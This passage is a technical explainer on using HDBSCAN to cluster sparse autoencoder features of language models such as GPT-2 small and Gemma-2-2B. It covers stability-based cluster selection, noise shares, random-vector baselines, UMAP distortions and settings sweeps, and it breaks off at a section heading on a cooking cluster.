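HDBSCAN treats every pair of points as joined by an edge whose length is their mutual reachability distance. Removing all edges longer than some radius leaves connected groups, and lowering the radius breaks these into smaller ones. Repeating this on all the edges would be slow, so HDBSCAN first finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the points with the smallest total length. Removing the edges longer than a given radius from this tree leaves the same groups as removing them from the full graph.

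The ten vectors form 45 pairs, but the spanning tree has only 9 edges. Four edges of length 4 connect the vectors within A and within B, and an edge of length 10 joins A to B. Two edges of length 40 connect the vectors within L, an edge of length 42 joins L to B, and an edge of length 90 joins the vector at 170 to the rest of the tree.

Campello and colleagues give a running time proportional to d × n² for n points in d dimensions. That is about 1.9 trillion elementary steps for the GPT-2 dictionary, which has 49,152 features in 768 dimensions. The method can compute distances as needed instead of storing them all. McInnes and Healy use spatial indexes to find the tree faster, but the hdbscan documentation recommends one common kind of index only for low-dimensional data.

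Cutting the edges from longest to shortest yields every DBSCAN* clustering in turn. This table leaves out groups of fewer than three:

| Radius in degrees | Clusters | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | all ten vectors | none |
| 42 to just under 90 | A, B and L together | 170 |
| 40 to just under 42 | A and B together; L | 170 |
| 10 to just under 40 | A and B together | L and 170 |
| 4 to just under 10 | A; B | L and 170 |
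| under 4 | none | all ten vectors |

No row contains A, B and L as three separate clusters. Separating A from B requires a radius below 10, but the vectors of L don't form a cluster until the radius reaches 40. The original DBSCAN, which allows border points, would find L from a radius of 20, because 60 and 100 would attach to the core point at 80. But A and B would still merge at 10. A single radius therefore cannot recover tight and loose families together. HDBSCAN can, because it can cut different branches of the tree at different radii.

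### The condensed tree

The full hierarchy has a branching for every edge, and most branchings only remove one or two points from a larger group. HDBSCAN simplifies the hierarchy with the minimum cluster size. Working down from the largest radius, it checks the pieces produced by each cut. If only one piece meets the minimum size, that piece continues the old cluster and the other points "fall out" of it. If two or more pieces meet it, the cut splits the cluster into new ones. If no piece does, the cluster ends.

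In the example, the vector at 170 falls out at a cut of 90, and the other nine remain the same cluster. At 42, those nine split into L and the six vectors of A and B, both large enough to count as clusters. L ends at 40. The six split into A and B at 10, and both of those clusters end at 4.

### Stability and selection

The condensed tree still contains clusters within clusters, so HDBSCAN needs a rule for choosing among them. Campello and colleagues adapt a statistical measure called excess of mass. If a cluster first appears at density λ_min, its excess of mass is the total amount of density above that level. However, a parent always has at least as much as any of its descendants, so the measure is useless for comparing them. Relative excess of mass solves this by counting density only up to the level λ_max at which the cluster splits or disappears:

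$$E_R(C) = \int_{C} \big(\min\{f(x),\lambda_{\max}(C)\} - \lambda_{\min}(C)\big)\,dx$$

For a finite set of points, density is the reciprocal of distance, λ = 1/distance, and the integral becomes a sum called stability:

$$S(C) = \sum_{p \in C} \big(\lambda_p - \lambda_{\mathrm{birth}}(C)\big)$$

Here λ_birth is the density at which the cluster splits off from its parent, and λ_p is the density at which point p leaves the cluster. A cluster scores well if it has many members and they stay together over a wide range of densities.

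| Cluster | Distance at birth | Distance at end | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 42 | 10 | 6 × (1/10 − 1/42) = 0.457 |
| A | 10 | 4 | 3 × (1/4 − 1/10) = 0.450 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 3 × (1/4 − 1/10) = 0.450 |
| L | 42 | 40 | 3 × (1/40 − 1/42) = 0.0036 |

HDBSCAN looks for the set of clusters with the highest total stability that contains no cluster together with one of its own ancestors. It works from the bottom of the tree upwards and gives each cluster the better of two scores:

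$$\hat S(C) = \max\Big\{S(C),\ \sum_{\text{children } C'} \hat S(C')\Big\}$$

If the children have the higher total, HDBSCAN keeps their selection. Otherwise, it selects the parent and discards all the clusters below it. Campello and colleagues show that this finds the best possible selection. In the example, A and B total 0.90 and their union scores 0.457, so HDBSCAN keeps both A and B. It also keeps L, which has no children. The vector at 170 belongs to none of these three clusters and becomes noise.

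The selection excludes the root, the cluster that contains every point, and the library does the same by default. If a dataset never splits into two large enough pieces, HDBSCAN therefore labels every point as noise, even if the points are all close together.

L has less than a hundredth of the stability of A or B. HDBSCAN keeps it only because its branch has no other candidate cluster, and a small change would remove it. If its vectors were three degrees closer to B, at 57, 77 and 97, the vector at 57 would connect to B at 39, before L could form at 40. L would never be a separate cluster, and all three vectors would become noise.

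If the user sets only the minimum cluster size, hdbscan uses the same number for k (minimum samples), which would be 3 in the example. Each vector in A or B would then need a third neighbour from the other group, so neither group could form a cluster alone. L could not form a cluster for the same reason. No true split would remain, and all ten vectors would be noise. The size of the smallest families that HDBSCAN can find therefore depends on both minimum samples and minimum cluster size.

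### Noise and degrees of membership

hdbscan gives each selected cluster a number and labels every remaining point −1, for noise. A point that falls out of a selected cluster partway through the cluster's life still belongs to it, though less strongly. Noise consists only of points outside every selected cluster.

Whether a point is noise can therefore depend on which level of the tree HDBSCAN selects. Suppose an eleventh vector lies at −12 degrees. Its core distance is 14, so it belongs to the union of A and B but falls out at 14, before A and B separate at 10. HDBSCAN selects A and B rather than their union, so the new vector is noise. It would have been a cluster member if HDBSCAN had selected the union. A feature broadly related to two narrow families can be labeled noise in the same way.

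For members, hdbscan also reports a membership strength, often called a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{\lambda_x}{\lambda_{\max}(C)}$$

Here λ_x is the density at which the point leaves its cluster, capped at λ_max, and λ_max is the highest density at which the cluster still has members. Noise points have strength 0. If the eleventh vector is at −6 degrees instead, it joins A at a distance of 8, so its strength is (1/8)/(1/4) = 0.5. The original nine members all have strength 1, even those in L, which is loose and barely stable. Strength is relative to other points in the same cluster, so a high value doesn't mean that the cluster is tight or reliable.

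The library can also estimate how strongly each point belongs to every cluster. This soft clustering suits narrow features that are related to two broader ones. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, write out the procedure. It begins with exemplars, the densest points of each cluster, since one centroid cannot represent a cluster of arbitrary shape. The distance part of the score compares the point's nearest exemplar in each cluster:

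$$M^{\mathrm{dist}}_C(x) = \frac{1/\min_{e \in C} d(x,e)}{\sum_{C'} 1/\min_{e \in C'} d(x,e)}$$

A second part uses λ_{x→C}, the density at which the point would join the cluster:

$$M^{\mathrm{tree}}_C(x) = \frac{\lambda_{x\to C}-\lambda_{\mathrm{birth}}(C)}{\lambda_{\max}(C)-\lambda_{\mathrm{birth}}(C)}$$

The combined score is the square root of the first part times the square of the second. After rescaling the scores to sum to 1 over all clusters, the procedure multiplies them by the estimated probability that the point belongs to any cluster at all:

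$$P(x \in \text{some cluster}) = \frac{\lambda_{x\to C^*}}{\lambda_{\max}(C^*)}$$

where C* is the nearest cluster. For the vector at 170, C* is L, which it would join at a distance of 90, so this probability is (1/90)/(1/40) = 0.44. Its distance scores are 0.53 for L, 0.24 for B and 0.22 for A. A vector that the ordinary labels treat as plain noise thus gets a substantial chance of belonging somewhere, mainly because its nearest cluster is itself so sparse.

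The second formula can only be a sketch of the calculation. Taken literally, it is zero or negative for every cluster that doesn't contain the point, because a point still attached when the cluster formed would be a member. Squaring a negative score would make an unrelated cluster look like a good match. The library's code is a better guide for implementing soft clustering.

### Choosing broader or finer clusters

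Sometimes the finest stable groups are narrower than the user wants, so hdbscan has an optional selection threshold, set as a distance. If a selected cluster split off from its parent at a distance below the threshold, the library replaces it with its nearest ancestor that split off above the threshold. With a threshold of 12 degrees, the union of A and B replaces them, because they separated at 10 degrees and their union split off at 42. L also split off at 42, so it stays.

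The threshold can merge subconcepts into a broader concept. If the features in A were about San Francisco's bridges and those in B about its parks, the result would be one group for the city. The vector at −12 degrees, which was noise when A and B were separate, would join that group. The threshold must use the same units as the distances. Twelve degrees corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.21 and a cosine of 0.98.

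A user can also change the selection rule. hdbscan's *API Reference* lists excess of mass, the stability rule above, as the default. The alternative, leaf selection, takes the clusters at the ends of the branches regardless of stability. In the example, both rules select A, B and L. If B moves three degrees closer to A, to 11, 13 and 15, the union of A and B lasts from 45 down to 7 and scores 0.72, while A and B score 0.32 each, or 0.64 together. Excess of mass then selects the union and L, while leaf selection still selects A, B and L.

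Leaf selection is suited to finding narrow groups of similar size. Vielhaben and colleagues chose it for that reason when clustering activations from vision transformers, a type of image model. Before clustering, they used UMAP to reduce the activations to 50 dimensions. Noise rates were still rather high, and they suggest this may be because they had sampled some regions too sparsely. Leaf selection can also increase noise, because points that belong only to a broader parent cluster are labeled as noise.

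The choice of distance can change which clusters are selected, even though it does not change the tree. With the moved B, excess of mass selects the union under both angle and Euclidean distance. Under cosine distance, the union has a stability of about 785 and A and B have about 829 each, so excess of mass keeps them separate. For small angles, cosine distance is roughly proportional to the square of the angle, which gives tight clusters much more weight. Two analyses of the same dictionary can therefore report different levels of grouping only because one used cosine distance and the other Euclidean.

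### Comparison with k-means

K-means is the usual alternative to HDBSCAN. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm starts with that many centroids. It assigns every point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimize the total squared distance between points and their centroids.

The angles of the ten vectors can serve as positions on a line. With three clusters, the best k-means solution puts A and B together, keeps L whole and gives the vector at 170 its own cluster. With four, the best solution still keeps A and B together and splits L into one vector and a pair, for a total squared distance of 510. Separating A from B instead would leave a total of 816, almost all of it within L. With five clusters, A and B separate, but L is still split. No number of clusters makes the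 three triples and the outlier the best solution, because dividing a loose group reduces the total squared distance more than separating two tight ones.

McInnes and Healy distinguish clustering, which finds natural groups and may leave points out, from partitioning, which assigns every point to a group. They argue that a partition will be poor whenever the data has no clear groups, and that nothing in the output will show this. Leaving points out is an advantage with SAE features because most of them may have no close neighbors. K-means would add those features to the nearest group and shift its centroid.

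A density cluster doesn't have to be compact. For example, if ten vectors are spaced 10 degrees apart, from 0 to 90, and a separate tight group lies far away, HDBSCAN groups the ten together because each is close to the next, even though the first and last are perpendicular. A chain like this might trace a curved structure in a model, but its members don't all resemble one another. HDBSCAN guarantees only that the points are connected through dense neighbours, so researchers need to check how similar a cluster's members are before using their average.

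### Groups without a density gap

HDBSCAN separates two groups only if the region between them is sparser than the groups. It tends to merge them if they overlap or if the density hardly changes at the boundary. Stricter settings can isolate the dense centres, but HDBSCAN then labels many of the surrounding points as noise.

Wiredu-Aidoo (2026), in *SPORE*, tested this on 28 datasets with known groups while introducing a new clustering algorithm. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the known groups and about 0 for chance. These are some of the results:

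| Dataset | Structure | HDBSCAN | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | three separate curved arms | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Isolation | three nested rings of different density | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Trapped Lovers, 3D | two dense groups inside a sparse shell | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Trapped Lovers, 2D | the same data flattened so that groups overlap | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Mk3 | three round groups, two of them overlapping | 0.57 | 0.88 |
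| G2mg_128_30 | two overlapping round groups in 128 dimensions | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| PBMC | immune cells in 50 dimensions | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Digits | handwritten digits in 64 dimensions | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Fashion | images of clothing in 784 dimensions | 0.02 | 0.35 |

HDBSCAN handled unusual shapes and uneven densities well as long as there were gaps between clusters. It scored lower than k-means on all eight examples that Wiredu-Aidoo chose to represent overlap and weak density contrast, with scores of 0.01 to 0.65 compared with 0.35 to 0.95 for k-means. The effect of overlap is clearest in the two versions of Trapped Lovers, where removing the dimension that separated the groups lowered HDBSCAN's score from 1.00 to 0.64.

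Wiredu-Aidoo gave k-means the true number of clusters, which helped it, but also helped HDBSCAN by trying up to 51 settings on each dataset and keeping the one that best matched the known groups. Averaged over all 28 datasets, this tuning raised HDBSCAN's score from 0.42 with default settings to 0.62, above the 0.54 for k-means. Someone clustering features from an unfamiliar SAE has no known groups to tune against, so the default score may be the more realistic guide. None of the datasets contains SAE features, and Wiredu-Aidoo was promoting a competing method, but the weakness follows from how HDBSCAN defines a cluster.

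Unrelated decoder directions are not much farther apart than related ones. Perpendicular features have a Euclidean distance of 1.41, and features with a cosine of 0.5 have a distance of 1. Suppose two families each have internal cosines of 0.5 and are perpendicular to each other and to everything else. Each member stays in its family from λ = 0.71 to λ = 1 and contributes 0.29 to the family's stability. If another feature has a cosine of 0.4 with the members of both families, and k is small enough for those members to set its core distance, it connects the families at a distance of 1.10, or λ = 0.91. Each member then contributes only 0.09 to its own family but 0.21 to the union, so excess of mass merges the two families because of a single intermediate feature.

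## Choosing the settings and reading the share of noise

HDBSCAN labels most features as noise when it runs on the decoder directions of a language-model SAE. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* (Lim, Tantia and Sinem, 2024) clustered the features of one SAE per layer for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma, more than 90% of the features were noise in every layer. In GPT-2, layer 4 had the largest share of features in clusters, at about 35%, and more than 90% of the last layer's features were noise under some settings.

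These figures come from an informal blog post about work in progress. The team had hoped to use the noise label to identify unwanted features, such as dead features or those that fire only on the markers at the beginning and end of a text. But the label covered most of the dictionary, so it couldn't separate those features from the rest.

Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on newer open SAEs, and later groupings use other methods. *ConceptViz* (2025) applies hierarchical clustering, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides all decoder directions among 512 or 768 groups, which leaves no noise label to count. For Mistral-7B, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* links every pair of features with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treats each connected set as a cluster. This amounts to single-linkage clustering cut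 at one fixed distance.

### How similar unrelated features are

A noise share is hard to judge without knowing how close two features would be by chance. Random unit vectors provide a baseline. Take one vector as the first axis of a d-dimensional space. Its cosine with a random unit vector is then that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates sum to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

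$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In many dimensions its distribution is close to normal. Among n random vectors, the expected number with a cosine above t is n times the normal tail beyond t√d. Setting this number to 1 gives the typical cosine of the nearest neighbour:

$$n\,\big[1-\Phi(t\sqrt{d})\big] = 1$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 24,576 vectors, the solution is 3.94 standard deviations above zero, which in 768 dimensions is a cosine of 0.14. Replacing n with the number of pairs in the dictionary gives the cosine of the closest pair in the whole dictionary.

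| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the SAE | 24,576 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 2,304 |
| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Typical nearest neighbour | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Closest pair in the dictionary | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Two features with a cosine of 0.3 are far closer than expected by chance in either model, although 0.3 sounds low. Most of Lim and colleagues' noise features in Gemma-2-2B probably have at least one related feature, because Michaud and colleagues found above-chance nearest-neighbour cosines in that model.

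The baseline is somewhat too low for real dictionaries, because decoder directions don't use all dimensions equally. If $v_i$ is the variance of the directions along their i-th principal axis, a better value for d is the effective dimension:

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

In Kendiukhov's Geneformer dictionaries, for example, features overlap on average as much as random vectors would in roughly 400 to 580 dimensions, although the actual space has 1,152. Using the lower dimension count would raise the nearest-neighbour cosine expected by chance by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. Some of the extra overlap comes from features that are actually related, so the corrected baseline is conservative.

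### Why so many features become noise

A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 1.31, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular features, so an unrelated feature's nearest neighbour is only 7% closer than an average feature. As HDBSCAN lowers the radius below about 1.3, unrelated features drop out of the root cluster one at a time and become noise. Only a feature with several neighbours much closer than that can stay in a cluster.

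Loose families are also at a disadvantage. Suppose a family separates from the background at a distance of 1.31, and its members all have cosines of 0.3 with one another, which is a distance of 1.18. Each member contributes 1/1.18 − 1/1.31 = 0.08 to the family's stability. If the cosines were 0.7 instead, each member would contribute 0.53. The looser family is real by the standard of the random baseline, but HDBSCAN can easily select a larger parent instead.

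The gap between the two models may come partly from dictionary size. The GPT-2 SAEs have 32 features per dimension of the residual stream and the Gemma SAEs have about 7, so the GPT-2 features have probably split further and have more close neighbors. This is only a guess, because the SAEs also differ in other ways. Running HDBSCAN on the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries would test it.

### What a noise label can mean

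HDBSCAN can label a feature as noise for different reasons, and the label doesn't show which one applies. The simplest is that the feature has no close relatives. In *A Fuzzy Classification Framework to Identify Equivalent Atoms in Complex Materials* (2023), HDBSCAN labeled 216 of 1,576 data points from palladium surfaces as noise, with both main settings at 20. The paper warns that isolated points in such data can be groups of their own. An SAE feature for one unusual word could be isolated in the same way and still be interpretable.

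In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) deliberately look for isolated features. They mapped written explanations of 36,864 features from an SAE for SmolLM2, a small open language model, and treated points far from any dense group as candidates for rare concepts. They also found a small region for dashes and list markers inside a large punctuation cluster. They say that clustering the whole dictionary often misses such specialized features. They present this as a case study and did not test how often isolated points are meaningful.

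Other noise features belong to groups that are too sparse to detect. *Unsupervised Learning Eigenstate Phases of Matter* (2019) ran HDBSCAN on simulated quantum systems and found that it labeled the points between two clusters as noise. The researchers suspected that these points were a third, sparser cluster. To check, they used spectral clustering, which let them specify the number of clusters.

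SAE features can have the same problem in an extreme form. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares the decoder directions of features for words that start with "a", or with "a" and a particular second letter. The median cosine between them was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008, or almost perpendicular, in one with 131,072. The paper picked the best available feature for each prefix without requiring it to be a good detector, so some may be poor matches. But if the features in a human category share almost no direction, no HDBSCAN setting will recover that category from decoder directions.

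Strict settings can also label closely related features as noise. For example, three GPT-2 features might have cosines of 0.8 with one another and no other close neighbors. With minimum samples at 2, each has a core distance of 0.63, and the triple stands out sharply. At 3, the core distance is measured to the third-nearest other feature, an unrelated one at 1.31, so the triple no longer stands out from the background. Lim and colleagues report 3 for both minimum samples and minimum cluster size, so their runs could not find such isolated triples, even though the minimum cluster size seems to allow them.

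Raising minimum samples generally increases noise, as *Unveiling Hidden Clustering* (2026), an analysis of radio bursts from space, also notes. The effect of minimum cluster size is less predictable. Raising it removes small clusters, whose members can become noise. But it can also prevent a parent cluster from splitting, so features that would have fallen between the two children stay in the parent. The palladium study found fewer groups as the minimum size rose but no obvious trend in the amount of noise.

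A feature's nearest-neighbour cosine helps separate these cases. If it is close to the random baseline, the feature is isolated, and no reasonable setting should cluster it. If the cosine is well above the baseline and the feature joins a small cluster when minimum samples drops from 3 to 2, the original setting was too strict. If the feature has several moderately close neighbours but never joins a cluster, it probably belongs to a loose group.

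### Settings in published runs

Few groups have published HDBSCAN settings for SAE features. Besides Lim and colleagues, Leask and colleagues used HDBSCAN in earlier work on calendar features in GPT-2. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used it on SAEs for ESM-2, a protein language model. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applied it to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, grouping features by their responses to moving stripe patterns. A dash in the table means the write-up doesn't give that value.

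| Work | Input | UMAP before clustering | Minimum cluster size | Minimum samples | Distance for HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | decoder directions | no, apparently only for display | 3 | 3 | cosine |
| Leask and colleagues | decoder directions | yes, to two dimensions | – | – | – |
| Simon and Zou | decoder directions | 15 neighbours, minimum distance 0.1, Euclidean | 5 | 3 | – |
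| *Beyond Black Boxes* | activation patterns | to two dimensions; 15 neighbours, minimum distance 0.1, correlation | 5 | 1 | Euclidean |

Lim and colleagues also set the selection threshold ε to 0.3. If their distance is 1 minus the cosine, this merges only clusters that separated from one another at a cosine above 0.7. The threshold does not affect the looser families that make up much of a dictionary. The post gives these settings in a note to an animation of the clusters, so they may not apply to every noise share it reports.

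Simon and Zou describe UMAP and then HDBSCAN, but don't explicitly say that they ran HDBSCAN on the UMAP output. They used the clusters for an interactive display. Their SAE has 10,240 features in only 320 dimensions, so even random directions would have a nearest neighbour at a cosine of about 0.21. They also rescaled each feature so that its highest activation is 1, which changes the length of its decoder vector. If they clustered these rescaled vectors, differences in length would have distorted the distances.

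*Beyond Black Boxes* set minimum samples to 1, so HDBSCAN in effect used ordinary single linkage until it selected clusters. This probably keeps noise low but also causes more accidental merges.

Settings from other fields are a poor guide. *EmbGen* (2026) clusters text embeddings with a minimum cluster size of 100 and minimum samples of 30. A family of ten split features could not form its own cluster under those values.

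### Clustering before or after UMAP

The main argument for running UMAP before HDBSCAN is that distances in many dimensions are nearly equal. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) gives this reason for reducing 384-dimensional text embeddings before clustering them. SAE features have the same problem, but UMAP solves it by discarding information that HDBSCAN needs.

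UMAP begins by finding a fixed number of nearest neighbours for each point. It then gives each link from point i to a neighbour j a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points i and j, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. UMAP adjusts the scale $\sigma_i$ for each point so that the point's weights add up to a fixed total, about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. It combines the weights from both ends of each link, then arranges the points in a few dimensions by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart.

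UMAP always gives a feature's nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. By chance alone, the 15 nearest neighbours of an isolated feature in GPT-2 would lie at distances from 1.31 to 1.33, and UMAP stretches this difference of 0.02 over the whole range from strong to weak links. A feature with close siblings at a distance of 0.77 gets the same total weight. The map therefore no longer reliably shows which of the two features was isolated, and HDBSCAN may put both in clusters. For this reason, a lower noise share after UMAP is not evidence that the reduction revealed hidden families.

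UMAP can also break up real families. Ten siblings with equal pairwise cosines are all the same distance apart, but no more than three points can be equidistant in a plane, so a two-dimensional map must place some siblings closer together than others. If this leaves a gap within the family, HDBSCAN can split it into separate clusters.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a distortion in Gemma-2-2B SAEs with about 65,000 features per layer. Two features about music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP view distorted their proximity. The paper also compares UMAP with a ball mapper graph, which covers the original points with overlapping balls and links balls that share points. For a set of everyday concepts in the middle layers, UMAP showed two major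 clusters, while the graph showed many smaller ones. These are selected examples from a paper that promotes the graph, so they show that the distortion happens but not how often.

UMAP can still find real groups. Lim and colleagues note that Leask and colleagues recovered a coherent group of calendar-year features with it. But the safer default is to cluster in the full space and use UMAP to display the result. If the full space yields almost no clusters, reducing to 10 to 50 dimensions instead of 2 makes it easier for siblings to remain equidistant. A user can then check each cluster in the original space. If its members' decoder cosines are no higher than the random baseline, UMAP probably created the cluster.

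### Sweeping the settings

No single pair of settings is right for every dictionary, so it is better to run many and look for results that change little between neighbouring settings. After removing dead features, setting dense ones aside and scaling the directions to length one, a reasonable sweep has these steps:

1. Try minimum cluster sizes of 3, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 20 with minimum samples of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Set both explicitly. The spanning tree depends only on minimum samples, so these 30 runs require only five trees.
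2. For each run, record the share of noise, the number of clusters and the size of the largest cluster, then plot all three against the settings.
3. Repeat the sweep on the same number of random unit vectors, ideally with the same effective dimension. This shows how many clusters the settings produce from nothing.
4. Repeat the promising runs. UMAP starts from a random state, so its route needs several seeds. HDBSCAN in the full space gives essentially the same answer every time, so drop a random tenth of the features instead and check whether the remaining ones stay together.

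Retraining the SAE from a different seed is a separate and harder test of stability.

These invented results for a dictionary with 24,576 features show why one number isn't enough:

| Run | Noise | Clusters | Largest cluster | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2 | 23,580 | 11,800 |
| 2 | 63% | 2,700 | 9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 78% | 640 | 41 | 8.4 |

Run 1 has the least noise but is useless because nearly the whole dictionary forms one cluster. Run 2 consists mostly of clusters of three features. Some may be genuine, but if random vectors also produce thousands of these clusters under the same settings, most of them are due to chance. Run 3 is the most promising, even though it has the most noise.

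Giant clusters arise partly because a cluster's stability is the sum of its members' contributions. Suppose 20,000 features stay connected while the distance falls from 1.35 to 1.32. Each contributes 0.017, for a total of 337. A tight family of ten features that lasts from 1.32 to 0.775 scores 5.3. If the giant cluster contains fewer than 64 such families and no other substantial clusters, HDBSCAN will select it instead of the families. Leaf selection avoids this but produces more small clusters.

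Sometimes a single cluster is the right answer. In *Clustering without clusters*, von Wegner and Hermann (2026) applied HDBSCAN to four simulated systems whose points form one connected shape, and to brain recordings from 50 people. HDBSCAN found one cluster every time, and it labelled none of the brain data as noise. The hdbscan library normally returns this result only if the user allows it to select the root of the cluster tree.

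K-means, in contrast, divided the simulated shapes into several clusters, and its centroids landed in nearly the same places across 50 simulations of each system. The same groups can therefore recur on every run even with no gaps between them. Step 4 can rule out unstable clusters, but it can't show that the stable ones are separate.

Automatic scores can also favour poor settings. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system for organizing claims from large collections of text, chooses HDBSCAN settings partly by minimizing outliers. On an SAE dictionary, that would favour Run 1. *Unsupervised Machine Learning Classification of FRB 20121102A across Distinct Active Episodes* (2026) chose settings for both UMAP and HDBSCAN by silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The search chose a UMAP minimum distance of 0.0, which lets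 points pack as tightly as possible. If a user computes the silhouette on the UMAP map, gaps created by UMAP raise the score. Computing it in the original space avoids this, but if noise points are left out, discarding every difficult feature would still raise a run's score.

The published cluster numbers allow a rough check on Lim and colleagues' GPT-2 results. They describe cluster 1,296 in layer 5, and hdbscan numbers clusters from 0, so that layer had at least 1,297 clusters. Their best layer had about 8,600 features in clusters. If the same settings apply, the average cluster in layer 5 had at most 6.6 members. This rules out one giant cluster of most of the features, but there could still be a large number of very small ones.

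### What to do with noise features

The simplest option is to leave noise features out. *EmbGen* excludes noise points from all later steps. For SAEs, this is the right choice when the aim is clean examples or reliable centroids. It is a poor choice for erasing a concept from a model, where missing a related feature, such as the absorbed "short" feature, does the most harm.

Running HDBSCAN again on the points that the first pass labeled as noise can recover some groups. *Pattern Intelligence* (2026), a system for finding patterns in medical billing, does this and also moves members with low membership strength back to noise. On an SAE, the second pass would make most sense with lower minimum samples, which could find isolated triples that a strict first pass misses. It needs its own random comparison because looser settings produce more chance groups.

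Another option is to assign each noise feature to the nearest cluster. The automotive study does this for every noise point, using cosine similarity to cluster centroids in the UMAP space. Neither the full assignment nor the similarity measure suits SAE features. Assigning every feature gives up the main advantage of HDBSCAN over k-means, which is that it can leave points unclustered. A UMAP map has no meaningful origin, so shifting the whole map would change the cosines without changing any distance between points. Cosine similarity between the original decoder directions doesn't have this problem.

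A minimum cosine with the cluster centroid keeps unrelated features out. If a cluster's five members have cosines of 0.5 to one another, each has a cosine of 0.63 with the centroid of the other four. With 1,000 clusters, a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.11 with its best-matching centroid. Any cut-off well above 0.11 therefore excludes most chance matches, but a feature at 0.25 would still be much less typical than the real members. A stricter rule is to accept a noise feature only if its cosine with the centroid is at least as high as the weakest member's cosine with the centroid of the others.

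Soft membership is better suited to features that lie between clusters, but its scores also need a cut-off. In the ten-vector example, even the outlier at 170 degrees got a substantial score. In a dictionary with 90% noise, accepting every small score would attach thousands of features to clusters they barely resemble.

Lim and colleagues suggest sorting noise features by their nearest neighbours, and propose a related method for steering a model away from a concept. The method places a ball of radius ε around every feature and connects features whose balls all share a common point, which forms a Čech complex. The user then steers away from every feature in the cluster and every feature connected to one of them. They had not yet tested the method, and it looks sensitive to the choice of ε. Two balls meet when their centres are no more than 2ε apart. Connecting related features with a cosine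 of 0.4 in GPT-2 requires an ε of at least 0.55, but at about 0.65 an unrelated feature would start to connect to its nearest neighbours by chance.

Features added by any of these methods should be labeled separately from the cluster's original members and left out of its centroid. Otherwise, each loosely related addition shifts the centroid toward itself, and the next noise feature is compared with a centroid that no longer represents the original members.

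## What clusters the published runs found

HDBSCAN leaves most features out, but the ones it does group often have an obvious theme. Lim and colleagues describe four clusters in detail, all from GPT-2 small:

| Theme | Layer | Features | What the features share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions | 0 | 17 | a category of words, in several spellings |
| "Side" | 5 | 5 | one word in different uses |
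| Weekdays and "yesterday" | 5 | 8 | a category of words |
| Cooking | 8 | 11 | a topic |

GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, generated the explanations of individual features. Every cluster except the weekdays also has an explanation of the whole group.

### Words and categories

The compass cluster has four features for "north", four for "south", three for "east", five for "west" and one for "northeast". Most seem to stand for a single spelling each. For "north", for example, Lim and colleagues list four forms ("north", "North", "northern" and "Northern") and four features. The cluster contains nothing for "southeast", "southwest" or "northwest". Either the SAE has no such features or HDBSCAN left them out, and Lim and colleagues don't say which.

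The SAE for layer 0 takes its input from the residual stream before the first layer has added anything, when the stream contains only the embeddings of the current token and its position. These features therefore can't depend on context. The cluster is evidence that GPT-2 gives compass words similar embeddings, but it provides little evidence of how the model uses them.

Lim and colleagues compare the cluster to the several base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found for one kind of text. The comparison fits the four "north" features better than the whole cluster of seventeen, because treating all seventeen as one unit loses the distinction between north and south. Clustering didn't improve the labels here either. The individual explanations for the "north" features were already correct, while the joint explanation is mostly about regions and localities and mentions "directional terms"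 only in passing.

The "side" cluster collects uses of a single word. Lim and colleagues describe these as different meanings, but the individual explanations only partly support that. Three concern sides or aspects of an argument or topic, a fourth concerns aspects of an item, and only the fifth, about dominance in a competition or hierarchy, is clearly different. Another cluster groups "points" in percentages, scores and directions. Clusters like these are subconcepts only in a weak sense, because what their features share is a word. Someone looking for features about sports scores would want points in a basketball game grouped with goals and runs, not with percentage points.

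The weekday cluster has seven features for days of the week and one for "yesterday". All of these words indicate when something happened, and similar text can follow them in a news report. Bricken and colleagues suspect that features with similar effects on the output have similar decoder directions. This cluster would fit that explanation, but Lim and colleagues didn't measure the effects of these eight features.

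Four chosen examples can't establish that later layers have more abstract clusters, even though these run from word forms in layer 0 to a topic in layer 8. There may be many topic clusters in layer 5 and many single-word clusters in layer 8.

### The cooking cluster

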